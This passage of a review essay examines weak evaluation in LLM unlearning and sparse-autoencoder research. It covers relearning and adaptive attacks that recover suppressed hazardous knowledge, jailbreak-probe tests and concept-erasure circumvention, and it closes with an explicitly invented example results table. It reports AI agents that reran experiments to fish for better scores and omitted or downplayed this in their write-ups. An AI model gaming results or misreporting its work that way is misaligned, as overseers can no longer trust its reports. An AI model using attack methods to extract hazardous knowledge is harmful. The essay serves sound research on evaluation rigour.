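SAEs steered much less well than a plain prompt, and using labelled examples to choose their features did not help. The same method did raise their poor detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that bad labels were largely responsible for it, but counting words did about as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels are partly to blame for the SAEs' results.

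Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded in *Steering LLMs?* by using better labels. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and tuned each feature's strength separately. On several forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA, a common way of training a small add-on, though still not as well as prompting.

This is a fair challenge to the size of the gap in *AxBench*, but the comparison with LoRA is weak because the LoRA score came from *AxBench* and its old concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is hard to beat because models learn to follow prompts during training, but it is still the method a developer would otherwise use.

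### Plain probes and random features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets to compare plain probes, which read a concept directly from the model's activations, with probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They chose conditions where SAEs seemed likely to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of text.

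In ordinary conditions, and when examples were few or one class was rare, they asked what SAEs add to the methods a researcher already has. Let $B$ be the ordinary methods and $S$ the SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the best method on one part of the data and measured it on another:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(\text{best of } B \cup S) - \text{score}(\text{best of } B).$$

This prevents a new method from winning just because somebody picked its best result after seeing the test scores. In ordinary conditions, an SAE probe was the best choice on 14 datasets, but adding SAEs slightly lowered the average score. SAEs also gave no meaningful gain when there were few examples or one class was rare. For wrong labels and changes in the type of text, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with a plain one and again found no overall advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent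 Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe how promising results for SAEs kept vanishing once they found a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a safety task. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on kinds of jailbreak that the probes had not seen. They expected SAE probes to do better than plain ones on this test, but the plain probe scored 0.999 and the SAE probes did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data to make the comparison fairer. The team had released the SAEs that *AxBench* used, so it had good reason to hope for a different result. It deprioritised SAE research and published its reasons.

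The plain probe scored 0.999, so no other method could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. The experiment could hardly have shown that SAEs were useful, only that they were unnecessary for this task. SAEs did help the team notice that every harmful request in its data was phrased as a command, never as a question. The team corrected this for both kinds of probe, which it admits tilted the comparison against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler tools to find similar faults in data.

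Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that even a perfect SAE might not beat a plain probe at such a task. He thinks the result is stronger evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts researchers can already name, while SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. That may be right, but it is a narrower claim than the early hope that SAEs would give a complete account of what a model represents.

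*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) runs a more basic test by checking whether the usual scores distinguish fully trained SAEs from SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reconstructed the data fairly well.

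"Random" is a little misleading here, because in one version each feature could still turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, and the rest of the network trained normally. The results on artificial data also depend on the setup. One design found 99.9 per cent of the features when they were equally common. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) raises the same caution about tests of this kind. Even so, scores that barely change when part of the learning is switched off are weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features. Unlearning scores have the same weakness when a simple filter can match them.

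### Concept erasure in image generators

Concept erasure is the subfield closest to unlearning. It changes an image generator so that prompts no longer produce a certain artist's style, object or kind of content. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham and others tested seven such methods and brought back supposedly erased concepts from all of them. They did this without changing the generators' weights, by searching for a soft token that made the generator draw the concept again.

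The seven-out-of-seven result is harder to interpret than the similar results for image defences. Other researchers had invented this kind of search to teach image generators new concepts from a few pictures, so a successful search may add some of the concept it appears to recover, as can happen with language models. Checking for this requires running the same search on a generator that never learned the concept.

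### Which faults belong to unlearning

Researchers often test unlearning methods only against attacks that existed before the method did, as they do with defences for image classifiers and language models. They also often fail to compare unlearning methods with a simple baseline, such as a filter or a system prompt, and the same is true of SAEs. Unlearning and jailbreak research both rely too much on automatic judges.

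Successful attacks are hard to interpret mainly when the claim being tested is that knowledge was removed. If a slightly altered picture fools a classifier, the defence has failed, and no control experiment is needed. But an attack on an unlearned model may teach it the right answer instead of recovering knowledge it still had. A re-test of unlearning can therefore overstate or understate how much knowledge remains, while a re-test of an image defence mostly errs by using attacks that are too weak.

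Damage to the model also distorts unlearning scores, because ruining a language model improves its forget score. With image defences, the main score penalises such damage, since a defence that ruins a classifier lowers its accuracy under attack. Defences for AI agents have a milder version of the unlearning problem, because an agent that does nothing cannot follow an attacker's orders.

Image-defence researchers corrected their practices the most. Within three years, adaptive tests went from rare to normal, and when those proved too weak, researchers built a shared set of attacks as a minimum standard. SAE research changed course faster, partly because people who had built the tools published negative results about them. Unlearning has similar cases, such as Rosati's later tests of RepNoise, and TAMPERBENCH could provide a shared set of attacks for the field. But unlearning still has no leaderboard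 that lowers a method's score when somebody finds a better attack.

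## Why weak tests are published and cited

Nobody seems to have directly studied why weak tests are published and cited in unlearning research. Some conditions that favour them are well documented, such as a literature that more than doubled within a year and experiments published without code. How much each contributes is mostly conjecture, and some of the evidence is about machine learning in general.

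### A literature that more than doubled in a year

Bogen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with a word beginning "unlearn" or the phrase "model forgetting". By 4 December 2024 they had found 810, the oldest from 1997.

| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 1997–2015 | 20 |
| 2016–2023 | 362 (3 of them in 2017) |
| 2024, to 4 December | 428 |

They call this cursory evidence. The search would also catch work on "unlearnable" data, which is a different subject, and the server itself has grown, but neither is likely to explain why 2024 brought more papers than the previous 27 years together. Surveys of the field also multiplied, and Thaker, Hu and colleagues could refer readers to ten of them for background.

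Fast growth can weaken reviewing, because a field can't train experienced reviewers as quickly as it attracts submissions. Lipton and Steinhardt suggested this in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which criticized papers that present speculation as explanation, fail to identify what produced an improvement, use mathematics to impress, or use words loosely. They also blamed complacency after rapid progress and poor incentives, but they labelled their discussion of causes as speculation. Unlearning research has clear cases of two of these faults. Unequally tuned comparisons obscure what produced an improvement, and the word "unlearning" is itself used loosely. It is not known whether unlearning papers get less experienced reviewers than other papers.

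### Rewards for proposing and for checking

*Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018) argued that rigour in machine learning had not kept up with the pace of publication, and that the field put too much weight on beating earlier results. It cited re-tests in which older methods, when properly tuned, did as well as newer ones.

A preference for wins can fill a literature with fragile methods even if every researcher is honest. Let $h$ be the share of new methods that would survive a strong attack, and $f$ the share of fragile methods that pass the test their developers actually run. If every sound method passes and only methods that pass get published, the share of published methods that are sound is

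$$\frac{h}{h+f(1-h)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $h = 0.1$. With a weak test that 80 per cent of fragile methods pass, 12 per cent of published methods are sound. With a strong test that only 10 per cent of fragile methods pass, 53 per cent of published methods are sound. Readers get most of the benefit of the strong test, but a team that switches to it from the weak one cuts its own chance of a publishable result from 82 per cent to 19 per cent.

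It is harder to show that checking other people's methods goes unrewarded. The 2018 re-test of image defences by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner won a best-paper award at a leading conference, so researchers can gain recognition by showing that a method fails. They probably get much less for confirming that one works, although nobody has measured this for unlearning.

Researchers seem to propose new unlearning methods faster than they check them. In 2025 Ren and colleagues sorted unlearning methods into 20 kinds, from gradient ascent to systems of agents that delete forbidden material from answers. Most of the nine methods that outside researchers have attacked with further training belong to a few of these kinds.

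### What a proper check costs

An outsider who wants to re-test a method must first get it to run. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) collected 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers, published between 2019 and 2024 in leading security, AI and computer vision venues. Six were purely theoretical, and 28 of the other 43 came with the code for their experiments. Only 12 of those 28 explained how to set up the software, run it and adjust the settings, and some of the released code needed more programming before it worked. Re-testing an average paper from this sample would therefore begin with a good deal of guesswork, though papers on language models may be easier to re-run.

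*MUBox* tested 23 methods on six kinds of forgetting task, including random records, whole classes and poisoned data. Even methods from top venues worked on some tasks but not on others. Most earlier papers had tested only random records or whole classes, which Li, Thuraisingham and Wei consider the simplest cases. *MUBox* used each method's original settings throughout, so some of the inconsistency may reflect poor tuning for the new tasks.

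Strong attacks take more work, but the cost of computing explains less than one might expect. TAMPERBENCH tries 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. If one run costs a few tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues estimate for thousands of training steps, all 40 cost around a thousand dollars. That is a lot for a student, but it hardly explains stopping a relearning test after 20 steps. The skill to design an attack for a particular defence is probably scarcer than money, as is the will to break something one has spent months building. This is also conjecture, but it fits the history of image defences, where developers had the right techniques but used them badly.

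Weak tests are also easier to publish when a paper doesn't say which attacker the method should stop. Thaker, Hu and colleagues report that most unlearning papers state no threat model. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts, though neither paper gives a count. Under the survey's criteria, blocking ordinary outputs can be enough for copyrighted text, where the worry is word-for-word copying, but a model that has unlearned hazardous knowledge should be equivalent to a retrained one. That standard is stricter than closed models need. Still, if a paper on weapons knowledge names no attacker, a reviewer has little basis for objecting to a test suited to copyright.

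### Researchers who grade their own methods

Developers of a method usually choose the attacks, the settings and when to stop. A 2023 NeurIPS competition took some of those choices away. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes how the organisers supplied a small model trained on face images and kept 512 retrained models secret. Entrants had to produce 512 unlearned models that an attacker could not tell apart from the secret ones. On the organisers' metric, where higher is better, retraining scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and simple gradient ascent about 0.06.

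The winner doubled the baseline's score but still fell well short of retraining. A team could easily miss that gap in a test it designed itself. But independent grading on one task has limits. *MUBox* included methods that had won first place in unlearning competitions, and these, like the other methods, performed inconsistently across tasks.

Developers have also released benchmarks together with their own methods. Eldan and Russinovich introduced the Harry Potter test with their method, and the WMDP team released its benchmark with CUT and later RMU. Liu recalls a "desperate lack of datasets and benchmarks" before 2024, so anyone with a new method might have had to invent a test as well. TOFU, which had no new method to promote, reported that all its baselines failed.

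That contrast suggests a bias, but three benchmarks are too few to establish one. The WMDP team tuned the older methods it compared with RMU and published the relearning experiment that went against its own approach. A subtler danger is that a team can end up fitting its method to the one kind of score it uses during development. RMU's developers, for example, had no large test of hazardous knowledge apart from their own multiple-choice questions.

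The choice of benchmark can decide which method comes first, even when nobody designed the test to favour one. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing which tasks count towards a combined score can change which model ranks first. Leaving privacy out of the combined score on TOFU also changed which method ranked first. Because much of the literature uses the same few benchmarks, an early success on one of them can attract follow-up work that uses the same benchmark.

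### What conference checklists changed

Conferences have tried to improve practice by asking researchers to fill in checklists about code, settings and statistics. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) examines the programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. NeurIPS also introduced a policy encouraging researchers to share code at the same time, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase.

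*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examined 10,405 checklist responses from language-technology conferences. Researchers reported more about their settings, computing use and summary statistics after the conferences introduced the checklist, and papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Researchers promised to release their code for only 46 per cent of submissions.

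These changes are useful, but they concern what researchers report. A team can meet every relevant checklist requirement by fully describing a 20-step relearning attack, including its seeds, settings and error bars. The checklist helps later researchers discover that the attack was weak, but it does not make anyone run a stronger one before publication.

### What developers use instead

If a company relied on unlearning to protect a public model, its customers, security testers and attackers would have reasons to look for faults. But leading developers mostly describe other safeguards. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, classes unlearning as an exploratory method. It warns that a little training on a small dataset may restore what unlearning removed, and that developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations",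 meaning controls they apply once a model is in use.

Documents about particular models fit this description. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The protections it lists against this are real-time classifiers on conversations, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for reporting weaknesses, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights, and the list does not include unlearning.

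OpenAI also did not cite unlearning when it described how it had made gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, safer during training. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the original training data, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o.

The companies' general safety frameworks reveal less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes one that only gives examples of possible measures, such as fine-tuning, misuse filters and staged release, and another that lists safety training, system prompts and filters on inputs and outputs. "Fine-tuning" could in principle include unlearning. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance, so a framework that doesn't mention unlearning is only weak evidence that the company doesn't use it.

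One possible exception is the training of Claude Opus 4.7, during which Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's abilities in computer security, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. The statement doesn't identify the technique. With Opus 5, according to Quartz (2026), the company withheld training aimed at computer security. The model improved anyway as its general abilities grew, and found software flaws in 79.4 per cent of one set of tests, almost as often as the stronger Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, with 4 successes to Mythos 5's 13.

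Companies have also moved away from arguing that their models lack dangerous abilities, which is the argument unlearning would support. Stein-Perlman observed on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They therefore have to keep dangerous users from reaching those abilities and thieves from taking the weights. A convincing unlearning method would let them argue instead that the abilities were gone, so they have a strong reason to want one.

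### Does the lack of use remove a check?

Real use can expose a fault that a small test missed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several classifiers for finding hazardous documents. On artificial test documents, the best classifier scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms, and the runner-up scored 0.94. When the team trained models on filtered data, using the runner-up alone lowered accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25. When they added the top-scoring classifier as a second step, accuracy rose slightly instead of falling. The team suspects that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

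Customers find other faults, such as failures on harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it admitted that its classifiers sometimes blocked such requests and promised to refine the classifiers after launch, CyberScoop reports. Models trained with RMU similarly failed on harmless questions that mentioned a virus, but it took a research team to notice. A company selling such a model to hospitals would probably have heard about the failures within days.

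Unlearning may plausibly lack a useful check, then, because few people depend on it. But companies may also avoid unlearning because the tests are poor or the results bad. Chen, Tucker and colleagues chose filtering partly because of the attacks by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki and colleagues, so those attacks influenced at least one developer, whatever effect they had on later unlearning papers. Putting a method to use also does not guarantee that it is tested carefully. Chen, Tucker and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, and left it to future work to test how much of that knowledge further training would restore.

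### The case for tolerating weak early tests

Liu argued in 2024 that people should not dismiss unlearning because it lacks guarantees. Companies release models they judge safe enough without a proof, and Liu wanted researchers to treat unlearning as one more safety tool and compare its benefits and drawbacks with those of content filters and safety training. Nobody knows in advance which weak methods will lead to stronger ones. If reviewers had demanded resistance to every attack in 2024, RMU might have stayed unpublished, and other researchers would have had no released model to break.

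The record since then partly supports this view. Researchers showed within months that RMU hides knowledge. By 2026 Xiao and colleagues and Sondej and colleagues were using Deeb and Roger's test on their own methods, and for some of these the test recovered far less knowledge than it did for RMU. On this view, the successful attacks are a sign that the field is correcting itself, much as research on image defences did.

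This is a good argument for publishing early methods with modest tests, but a much weaker one for the claims that some papers attach to them. RMU would have been just as useful to later researchers if everyone had described it as a way to lower scores on ordinary questions. The correction has also been uneven. The survey that found most evaluations still limited to prompts covers work up to mid-2026, two years after the first attacks on RMU. It concludes that no family of methods it reviewed achieves true forgetting.

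## Norms that would make method papers more trustworthy

Most faults in unlearning papers have known remedies. The fullest list comes from research on image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes each item on its checklist because the researchers knew of several broken evaluations in which following it would have revealed the flaw. For unlearning, Thaker, Hu and colleagues ended their study of benchmarks with recommendations, and Feng and colleagues proposed rules for attacks.

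The evidence for these norms mostly shows that ignoring them led people to wrong conclusions. There is much less evidence that methods become sounder once a field adopts them.

### A stated attacker and a claim to match

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because some attacker can always do something drastic. Thaker, Hu and colleagues suggest that a paper on language models should specify whether the attacker can send any string or only ordinary questions, whether the attacker can download the weights, whether the developer's server returns the probability of each token, and how many queries it allows. They also ask whether the attacker kept a copy of the model from before unlearning, since comparing it with the unlearned model may reveal what changed.

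Researchers should also assume that the attacker knows how the method works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to depend on a small secret, as encryption depends on a key, if the secret is easy to replace and impossible to extract. RMU's random direction would probably fail this test against anyone who has the weights, because Łucki and colleagues could estimate which directions to remove using only the unlearned model.

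The norm applies to attackers too. If a paper claims that its defence withstands changes to an image up to a certain size, fooling the defence with a different kind of change is useful research but doesn't disprove the claim. Likewise, relearning attacks on RMU are useful but don't disprove what the RMU paper claimed.

Stating a threat model takes a paragraph and no computing. The main drawback is a weaker headline claim, since reviewers would have to strike out any claim that goes beyond the tests. Stating one helped in the case of TAR, because Qi and colleagues could attack it within agreed limits, and the developers then narrowed their claims.

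### Equal tuning and enough seeds

To make a comparison fair, researchers should give every method the same number of tuning trials, the same rule for choosing among those trials and the same limit on damage to the model. They should also report the number of trials. Tuning five rival methods with 30 trials each adds 150 runs, which is a burden for a small laboratory.

Shared software reduces the work of treating methods equally. When Dorna and colleagues began their OpenUnlearning package, the published code for TOFU and for MUSE used different formulas for NPO, and RMU's code worked only with WMDP. The package now runs nine methods on all three benchmarks, and other researchers have added their own methods to it. RMU did well on TOFU after tuning, which is some evidence that equal treatment changes rankings.

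Single runs need a different remedy. Lanyon and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between training more original models and repeating unlearning on each one. If training a model costs $c_{\text{train}}$ and an unlearning run with its evaluation costs $c_{\text{unlearn}}$, the best number of runs per model is about

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}},$$

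where the two variances are those that come from unlearning and from training. Suppose that the variances are equal and that training costs 16 times as much as an unlearning run. Then $J$ is 4. A budget of 100 unlearning runs pays for five models with four runs each, or for one model with 84 runs. The five models give an average with half the standard deviation.

This is affordable on TOFU, while on WMDP several public models have to stand in for the training seeds.

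### A model that never had the knowledge

Researchers should also run every relearning attack on a reference model. Thaker, Hu and colleagues recommend working with facts added in a short extra round of training, as in TOFU, because training a reference model without those facts then takes little compute. The drawback is that such facts seem easier to erase than weapons knowledge learned in ordinary training.

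Training a model on data with hazardous biology filtered out is expensive, but researchers can download the one O'Brien and colleagues released and its unfiltered counterpart, and run their attack on both.

This norm has the best evidence, because both Siddiqui and colleagues and the *K-Bench* researchers needed a retrained model to interpret their results.

### Attack results plotted against budget

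Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to plot an attack's success rate against its budget, up to the point where the attack always succeeds, and to check that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate. The curve can expose a faulty attack as well as a weak defence. An attacker who can change an image without limit should be able to reduce a classifier to guessing. Similarly, enough training on hazardous text should teach any capable model the answers, so a relearning curve that never rises suggests a mistake in the attack.

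The doubling check is not enough by itself. BECON would almost have satisfied it between 5 and 10 passes through the harmful data, but it had lost most of its protection by 50 passes. Researchers should therefore run an attack well past the point where it stops improving on an undefended model.

Plotting an attack's results against training length takes little more compute than the longest run, because the researcher can save copies of the model during that run and test each one. Zloczower and colleagues, who drew such curves, note that their learning rate followed a schedule set for the whole run, so the early copies don't show what an attacker could achieve with a run planned to be short.

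### Attacks designed for the method

Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation "fundamentally flawed" if it includes no attempt at an adaptive attack. Running published attacks at their default settings doesn't count, because other researchers tuned them against other defences. To build their adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues read each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, wrote a new attack objective, chose a way to optimise it, and repeated the process using what they learned from each failure.

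Two checks help show whether an adaptive attack is strong. It should do at least as well as every general-purpose attack, which neither of the adaptive attacks on RepSelect did. It should also succeed against a model known to be vulnerable, a check that Deeb and Roger ran with invented birthdays.

This is probably the hardest norm to meet, because few researchers have the skills it requires. Work on image classification suggests that it is necessary but not sufficient, since developers had tried adaptive attacks on most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues bypassed. Tramèr and colleagues add that a successful attack discredits a defence's evaluation but does not prove the technique worthless.

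### Released models and held-out questions

Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release their code and the exact model they tested, with a single command that runs the whole defence. An eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested image defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Releasing a model takes its developers little effort. RMU's release let two teams attack the same weights in different ways, so a faulty reimplementation could not explain their results.

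Benchmark designers should keep some test questions secret, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues recommend, including some in formats that the public questions don't use, so that nobody can fit a method to them. WMDP's questions cost about $50 each to develop, so 300 new ones might cost around $15,000, and someone independent has to keep them and score the answers. Secret questions don't conflict with open methods, because the tester can replace them if they leak.

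Held-out questions help only if researchers test on them and don't train on them. The safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF comes with a separate test set, but Thaker, Hu and colleagues found two papers that claimed successful unlearning after training and testing on the same data. They ask reviewers to check for this overlap.

### Outside tests before strong claims

Before claiming that knowledge is gone from the weights, or that a model is safe to release openly, a developer should let other people try to disprove the claim. The record of failed re-tests strongly supports this norm. Outside testing takes time and money and delays publication. Prizes, like those in the contest Nasr and colleagues held, can attract testers.

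Testers may have to give up some independence to get access to a model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. It disclosed this at the top of its report, as every tester should. A better agreement would let the developer remove confidential details but not unwelcome findings.

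Outsiders also need enough information to reach a verdict. In a recent round of reviews, the research group Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, but did not have enough information to judge four others, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Where the recommendations conflict

For unlearning specifically, Feng and colleagues also want researchers to disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information an attack may put into the model, and to report how much leaks in each answer format. They also suggest using tests of memorisation as a high bar for showing that unlearning has failed. If a model still counts as having memorised a text, unlearning has failed, but passing such a test doesn't show that it succeeded.

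The injection budget is compatible with Carlini and colleagues' advice to imagine an attacker with unlimited patience, because the two apply to different claims. A researcher testing whether knowledge is still in the weights has to limit what the attack can teach or subtract what a reference model learns from it. There should be no such limit when testing whether an attacker can get a dangerous model, since an attacker doesn't care where the answers came from.

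The budget is also hard to measure, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated how much a prompt could hold, not how much the search had put into it. Readers would learn more from a list of the data that the attack used.

Researchers also disagree about how widely to test. Feng and colleagues want every format covered, because they think an unlearned model should not reveal the material in any form. Thaker, Hu and colleagues object to testing every method against a "kitchen sink" of attacks that its developers never meant it to withstand. Carlini and colleagues take a middle position, keeping attacks within the stated threat model but expecting anyone who proposes a general defence to test it more broadly. That seems the best rule for unlearning too. If a paper claims only that chat users won't get hazardous answers, a leak in multiple choice is a reason for concern but doesn't refute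 the claim.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues, like Yoon and colleagues, would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing specific training data. They would call the suppression of hazardous topics "censorship" or "alignment". A renamed method would still need the same tests.

None of these lists can replace judgement. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy their whole checklist and that some of the strongest defences of the time did not, so reviewers would be misusing it if they scored papers against it.

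### What the competitions taught

The 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition put several of these norms into practice. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions. Entrants were given a model that predicts people's ages from photographs and had to make it forget some of the people it was trained on, in about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

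For each forgotten photograph, the organisers compared the outputs of many unlearned models with those of many retrained ones. They then tried a range of simple rules for telling the two groups apart. If a rule mistakes one kind of model for the other at rates $\text{FPR}$ and $\text{FNR}$, the estimated difference is

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\},$$

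where $\delta$ is a small fixed allowance. With $\delta$ at zero, a rule that is wrong half the time gives 0, and one that is wrong a tenth of the time in each direction gives about 2.2. The organisers kept the largest value for each photograph, which is the result of the strongest attack. They combined these values into a forgetting score $\mathcal{F}$ and multiplied it by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to retraining:

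$$\text{score} = \mathcal{F}\times\frac{\text{RA}}{\text{RA}^*}\times\frac{\text{TA}}{\text{TA}^*}.$$

Here RA is accuracy on the retain set, TA is accuracy on new photographs, and the stars mark the retrained model's values. Because the score includes both accuracies, a method could not win by ruining the model.

The choice of rule mattered because a rule with two cut-offs could separate some methods' outputs from a retrained model's when a single cut-off could not. The leading methods kept their order when the organisers tried versions of the evaluation that needed less compute, so smaller groups may be able to copy the design. But the competition measured the removal of particular records from a small image model, which is very different from removing an ability from a language model.

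SemEval-2025 Task 4, an unlearning competition for language models, was closer to current practice but had weaker controls. Teams had to remove long invented documents, personal details in short biographies, and real documents taken from the model's original training data. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), one of the entries, reports that the organisers first trained two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, to memorise this material. The organisers' summary, *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), reports that most systems had difficulty removing all of it while keeping the model useful.

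The shared test at SemEval-2025 Task 4 put the entries on one scale, but it could not make up for a doubtful measure. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports that its method scored 0.964 on the forgetting tasks with the larger model, but that MMLU fell by 46 per cent. The runners-up among 26 teams scored 0.944 on the tasks and only 0.487 overall. Their paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), argues that the competition's measures, membership inference and word overlap, could not fully establish successful unlearning.

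The organisers supplied no retrained reference because retraining a language model from scratch takes too much compute. That is true for the real documents, but for the invented ones they could probably have repeated only the extra round of training, leaving out the forget set, as TOFU does.

### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the test and the main measure before running the experiment. It is common in clinical trials and psychology. It would stop researchers from choosing the benchmark, the score or the length of the attack after seeing the results, and they would lose little except some flexibility. In a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan before any results exist, so a negative result cannot count against publication.

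Machine learning researchers have tried both on a small scale. NeurIPS hosted a workshop of registered reports in 2020, and *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) lists a successor in 2021. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) shows how simple the process can be. The researchers put each plan in a public code repository, which recorded the date, and named one main measure in advance. They also catalogued every idea they tried, including abandoned ones, and published a negative result.

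That study also restates the known limitation that researchers can preregister an experiment and still not publish a disappointing result. Registered reports address this, though there is little evidence yet on whether they make machine learning results more reliable. For unlearning, it would be most useful to fix the attack budget in advance, while leaving researchers free to add stronger attacks later.

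### Can AI agents make outside tests cheaper?

AI agents can already do much of the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers, and R&D World quotes one researcher as saying the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

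That mix of strengths suits re-testing better than invention. If rebuilding a defence takes five times as long as attacking it, and agents cut the human work of rebuilding by four-fifths, the whole re-test takes a third of the human time. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* found that coding assistants also designed stronger attacks after reading a defence's code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But the computing bill may be large, since the same article reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

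The bigger obstacle is trusting the agents' results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method. The better one achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a recent human method. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments to raise their scores by luck, and one described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". That agent's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other's left them out. Both agents also oversold the novelty of their methods, and staff had to check every result.

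An agent's report that a defence held is hard to check. The agent may have attacked badly, stopped early or described the work misleadingly, and finding out could take as long as doing the test. A successful attack is much easier to verify, because a person can rerun it once on held-out questions, with a reference model for comparison. It is also legitimate to rerun an attack and keep the best result, since a real attacker can do the same, provided the final score comes from fresh questions. Agents are therefore useful now for finding failures, but researchers should not accept an agent's word that a method is safe.

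### A reporting template, filled in as an illustration

The method, "Sandbar", and all the results below are invented. They show how a paper could report its tests on about one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With ordinary or adversarial prompts, the model answers hazardous biology questions about as poorly as one that never learned the subject. No claim that the knowledge is gone from the weights. |
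| Attacker | Knows how Sandbar works; sends a closed model up to 1,000 prompts per question; sees only its written answers; cannot train it |
| Reference model | Same size and design, trained on data without hazardous biology |
| Tuning | 30 trials each for Sandbar, RMU and NPO; at most 1 point lost on MMLU |
| Seeds | 5 unlearning runs on each of 3 public models; a reference exists for one, used in the tables below |
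| Simple baseline | An input filter withheld 91% of hazardous questions and 2% of harmless ones |
| Damage | MMLU from 58% to 57%; harmless questions that mention a virus from 55% to 52% |
| Questions | 300 held-out questions, kept and scored by an outside group |
| Adaptive attack | Prompt search aimed at the layers Sandbar changes, fitted to 20 other multiple-choice questions (40 bits of answers) |
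| Outside test | The same group, free to publish without approval, tried another learning-rate schedule: 51% for Sandbar and 39% for the reference after 3,200 steps |
| Release | Code, unlearned models and logs of every attack, including failed ones |

Correct answers by format:

| Format | Original | Sandbar | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 64% | 31% | 30% |
| Short written answer | 38% | 6% | 5% |
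| Full explanation | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Short written answer, best adversarial prompt | 41% | 9% | 7% |

Multiple-choice accuracy after relearning on separate facts, using the best of five learning rates:

| Training steps | Sandbar | Reference |
|---|---|---|
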